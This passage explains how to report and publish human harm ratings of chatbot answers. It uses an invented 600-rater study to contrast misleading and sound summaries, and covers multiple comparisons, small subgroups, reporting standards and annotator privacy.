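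The 12,000 ratings came from only 600 people. Comparing the raters' averages gives a standard error of 0.60 × √(1/300 + 1/300) = 0.049, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.014 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.22. Treating all the ratings as independent ignores the fact that each person gave many of them. It gives a standard error of 1.14 × √(1/6,000 + 1/6,000) = 0.021, which puts the gap 5.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value far below 0.001.

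Bonferroni's correction for eight comparisons multiplies the p-value by eight, which gives 0.11. The matching interval runs from −0.01 to 0.25.

### Two summaries of the same study

A misleading summary might read:

> We analysed 12,000 ratings and found that older people consider the chatbot's answers significantly more harmful than younger people do (p < 0.001). The chatbot is biased against older users.

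A sound one might read:

> On a five-point harm scale, the 300 raters aged 40 and over scored these 20 answers 0.12 points higher than the 300 younger raters did (95% interval 0.02 to 0.22, p = 0.014). Age was one of eight planned comparisons. After correction for all eight, the interval is −0.01 to 0.25 and p is 0.11. Both intervals exclude 0.3 points, the smallest gap we had decided in advance would make us change our filter. We can't tell from the scores whether older raters saw more harm or used the scale differently.

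The sound version is based on the number of raters rather than the number of ratings, because the evidence for an age gap depends mainly on how many people took part. The p-value in the first version was so small because it was based on the number of ratings.

"Older people" becomes "the 300 raters aged 40 and over" because the raters are volunteers who may not resemble other people their age. "The chatbot's answers" becomes "these 20 answers" for a similar reason. The standard error of 0.049 allows for the choice of raters but treats the answers as fixed. Suppose the age gap varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the researchers want to generalise to other answers of the same kind. The standard error is then

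√(0.049² + 0.15² / 20) = 0.059

and the interval, before any correction, widens to between 0.00 and 0.24. The American Statistical Association, or ASA, published a task force statement on significance testing which advises researchers to identify, where possible, the sources of variation that their results leave out. Here the wording "these 20 answers" does that.

"Scored higher for harm" replaces "consider more harmful" because the study has no vignettes or other evidence that the two age groups use the rating categories the same way.

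The corrected version replaces "significantly", which many readers take to mean "considerably", with the size of the gap, its interval and the limit of 0.3. It also shows that the average gap is too small to matter, which is the study's best-supported finding and is missing from the misleading version. The estimate is 3.7 standard errors below 0.3, so the evidence for this finding is much stronger than the evidence that there is a gap at all. If a headline has room for only one fact, the writer could say that older and younger raters gave these answers similar harm scores. "Similar" is justified because the researchers defined it before they saw the data.

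That conclusion is about the average gap across 20 answers, in which large gaps in opposite directions would cancel out. The gap on any one answer has a 95% interval of about 0.18 points either side. Since the filter blocks individual answers, the paper should also report all 20 gaps and label them as exploratory.

The sound version gives the results before and after correction because readers may need either. A reader who cared only about age from the start can use the uncorrected p-value, but one who wants to know whether any of the eight characteristics made a difference needs the corrected one. Printing only the interval from 0.02 to 0.22 beside the corrected p-value of 0.11 would be confusing, because the interval excludes zero but the p-value is above 0.05.

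The sentence about bias should be removed entirely. Both groups rated the same answers, so the study contains no evidence about how the chatbot treats older users.

### "No difference" among 15 veterans

Another of the eight comparisons is between the 15 raters who have served in the armed forces and the other 585. The veterans' scores are 0.20 points higher, with a standard error of 0.157, a p-value of 0.20 and a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.51. A careless summary would read:

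> There was no difference between veterans and other raters (p = 0.20).

The observed gap is in fact larger than the one between the age groups. It isn't significant because there are so few veterans, and the interval includes both zero and gaps well above 0.3. If veterans really did score the answers 0.3 points higher, a study with 15 of them would have had a 48% chance of detecting it, or 21% after Bonferroni's correction. A better summary is:

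> The 15 veterans scored the answers 0.20 points higher than the other 585 raters did (95% interval −0.11 to 0.51, before correction for eight comparisons). The study included too few veterans to tell whether there is no gap or one large enough to change our filter.

"We found no significant difference" would be accurate, but many readers would remember it as "no difference". Researchers make the same mistake in their own papers. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding treated it as a sign that the effect did not exist. *Interpreting statistical significance*, by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, calls it wrong to claim "no effect" when a wide interval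 includes important benefits or harms.

The company could test for the gap with a fairly small study. A single planned comparison of about 64 veterans with as many other raters would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3.

Cochrane Kidney and Transplant's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017) recommends describing every result by its size and certainty, and using similar words for similar results. The table adapts this idea to gaps between raters, using the 0.3 limit from the invented study.

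| 95% interval for the gap | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.22 | Group B's scores were slightly higher, by less than would matter for this decision. |
| −0.08 to 0.12 | Any gap between the groups is too small to matter for this decision. |
| 0.05 to 0.45 | Group B's scores were higher, but we can't tell whether the gap is large enough to matter. |
| −0.11 to 0.51 | The study was too small to tell whether there is a gap that matters. |
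| 0.35 to 0.75 | Group B's scores were higher by enough to matter for this decision. |

### What published guidance asks for

Statisticians disagree about whether to use the phrase "statistically significant". Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed. A 2019 editorial in an ASA journal went further and recommended dropping both the phrase and "p < 0.05". The ASA task force replied that p-values and significance tests are useful and that researchers should not abandon them. It added that a threshold can help when someone has to act, provided it reflects the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. The sound summary fits both views because it gives exact p-values without the phrase and ties its threshold of 0.3 to a decision.

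The task force also warns that highlighting a few persuasive results can distort the evidence even if the paper reports every result. This is a good reason to mention the eight comparisons in the abstract as well as in an appendix.

The American Psychological Association's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020) require an exact p-value for every test and, when possible, an effect size with a confidence interval. They also call for the number of cases, mean and standard deviation in each subgroup, the reasoning behind the sample size, and a clear separation of planned from exploratory analyses. A paper on the invented study following these standards would have to report the veteran comparison and the other six in as much detail as the age comparison.

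*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), requires survey researchers to publish the exact questions, the recruitment method, any payment, the dates, the checks on data quality and the weighting. They also have to say if they did not weight the data, and identify any AI-generated responses, which do not count as participants.

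Two of these rules fit poorly with psychology's. AAPOR lets researchers wait until someone asks before disclosing the number of people behind a subgroup estimate, and then gives them 30 days to respond. That is too late for a claim about 15 veterans, so psychology's rule is better here.

The two standards conflict more seriously over intervals. Under the psychologists' standards, researchers should report an interval wherever one is possible. But most studies of AI outputs use paid volunteers from online panels, not random samples of the public. For such samples, AAPOR allows researchers to report a measure of precision only if they define it, describe the model behind it in detail and explain how they validated its assumptions. Otherwise, they must state that they provide none.

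The survey researchers have a point, because more volunteers make an interval narrower without making the volunteers more typical. But if the company printed the gap of 0.12 alone, readers would have no idea how much of it could be chance. Researchers can satisfy both sets of rules by publishing the interval with an explanation:

> The raters were paid volunteers from an online panel, and the results are unweighted. The interval treats the raters in each age group as a random sample of panel members of that age. It doesn't cover differences between the panel and the public.

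To check the assumption, they could compare the gap among raters recruited on different days, or repeat part of the study with another panel.

Guidance on evaluating AI increasingly covers the same topics. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend justifying the sample size, describing the raters' demographics and using measures that preserve the variation in subjective ratings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about how researchers recruited and paid human judges, how reliable the judges were and whom they fail to represent.

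*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models, calls for the number and qualifications of human graders and a statistic or short summary of how much they disagreed. When experts mark answers against a key, disagreement usually means that some of them made mistakes. In harm ratings, it can reflect different but reasonable judgements, so a low agreement statistic on its own could wrongly suggest that a study was careless. Printing the full distribution of scores beside the statistic avoids this problem.

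A checklist won't prevent misleading summaries by itself. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language technology. Five of the questions concern human annotators: their instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics. Authors answered "yes" to these far less often than to the others, which Jinnath and Zhao treat as low compliance. However, "not applicable" is the right answer for the many papers that have no annotators. Short or missing explanations are better evidence of carelessness. When authors in the main track answered "no" and had to give an explanation, they wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing, 44.9% of the time. The checklist also doesn't ask for the number of raters in each group or the number of comparisons,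 so the company's researchers could answer "yes" to every question and still publish the misleading summary.

### Releasing ratings without exposing raters

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail that researchers can publish: one label per item, the distribution of labels, each anonymous rater's labels, or each rater's labels with demographics. It recommends the last level when researchers can provide it responsibly.

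In the invented study, only the last level would let outsiders check the age gap. If the company published just the distribution of scores for each age group, a reader could calculate the gap (0.12) and the standard deviation of the scores (1.14), but not the standard deviation of raters' averages (0.60). The reader could then calculate only the wrong standard error, 0.021.

Prabhakaran and colleagues report a small gap that needs this kind of checking. In a dataset of judgements about whether texts were positive, they measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority label. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37 (p = 0.03), a d of about 0.19. The degrees of freedom in their test correspond to 2,390 annotators, but their table lists 1,481 for the dataset. Reporting the number of annotators in each group would have exposed the mismatch.

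Detailed data can also identify people. The table of raters in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* lists only one person as "Mixed/Other" in DICES-990, where each rater judged about 430 conversations. Anyone who knows that this person took part could look up all of their answers. Combining characteristics makes more people identifiable. Two genders, three age groups, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and ten regions make 1,200 combinations. If 600 raters were assigned to these at random, with each combination equally likely, about 61% would be the only person with their combination.

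Raters can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) explains that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online tasks, gives workers IDs that Amazon also uses elsewhere, so a web search for an ID can turn up that worker's product reviews. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) asks developers to take extra care that published demographics don't make annotators identifiable. AAPOR now requires researchers to consider what readily available AI tools could infer from the data. These tools make free-text comments riskier to publish than scores.

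The company could replace the platform's IDs with random ones and publish every rating with only the rater's age group attached. Outsiders could then reproduce the main result. The veterans are too few to label safely in a public file, so the paper would report their average and interval, and other researchers could apply for the full data under a confidentiality agreement. AAPOR lets researchers withhold datasets for up to a year after publishing their findings so they have time for their own analyses.

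### What to publish

- The number of raters in each group, as well as the number of ratings.
- The share of each group's ratings in every category, overall and for each item.
- Every comparison, planned or not, with its gap, interval and exact p-value.
- How the researchers recruited, paid and weighted the raters, or a statement that they used no weights.
- The rules for excluding raters, the number excluded from each group, and the gap with those raters included.
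- The statistical model, the code and the preregistered plan, with any changes to it.
- Each rater's scores under a random ID, with as much demographic detail as privacy allows.
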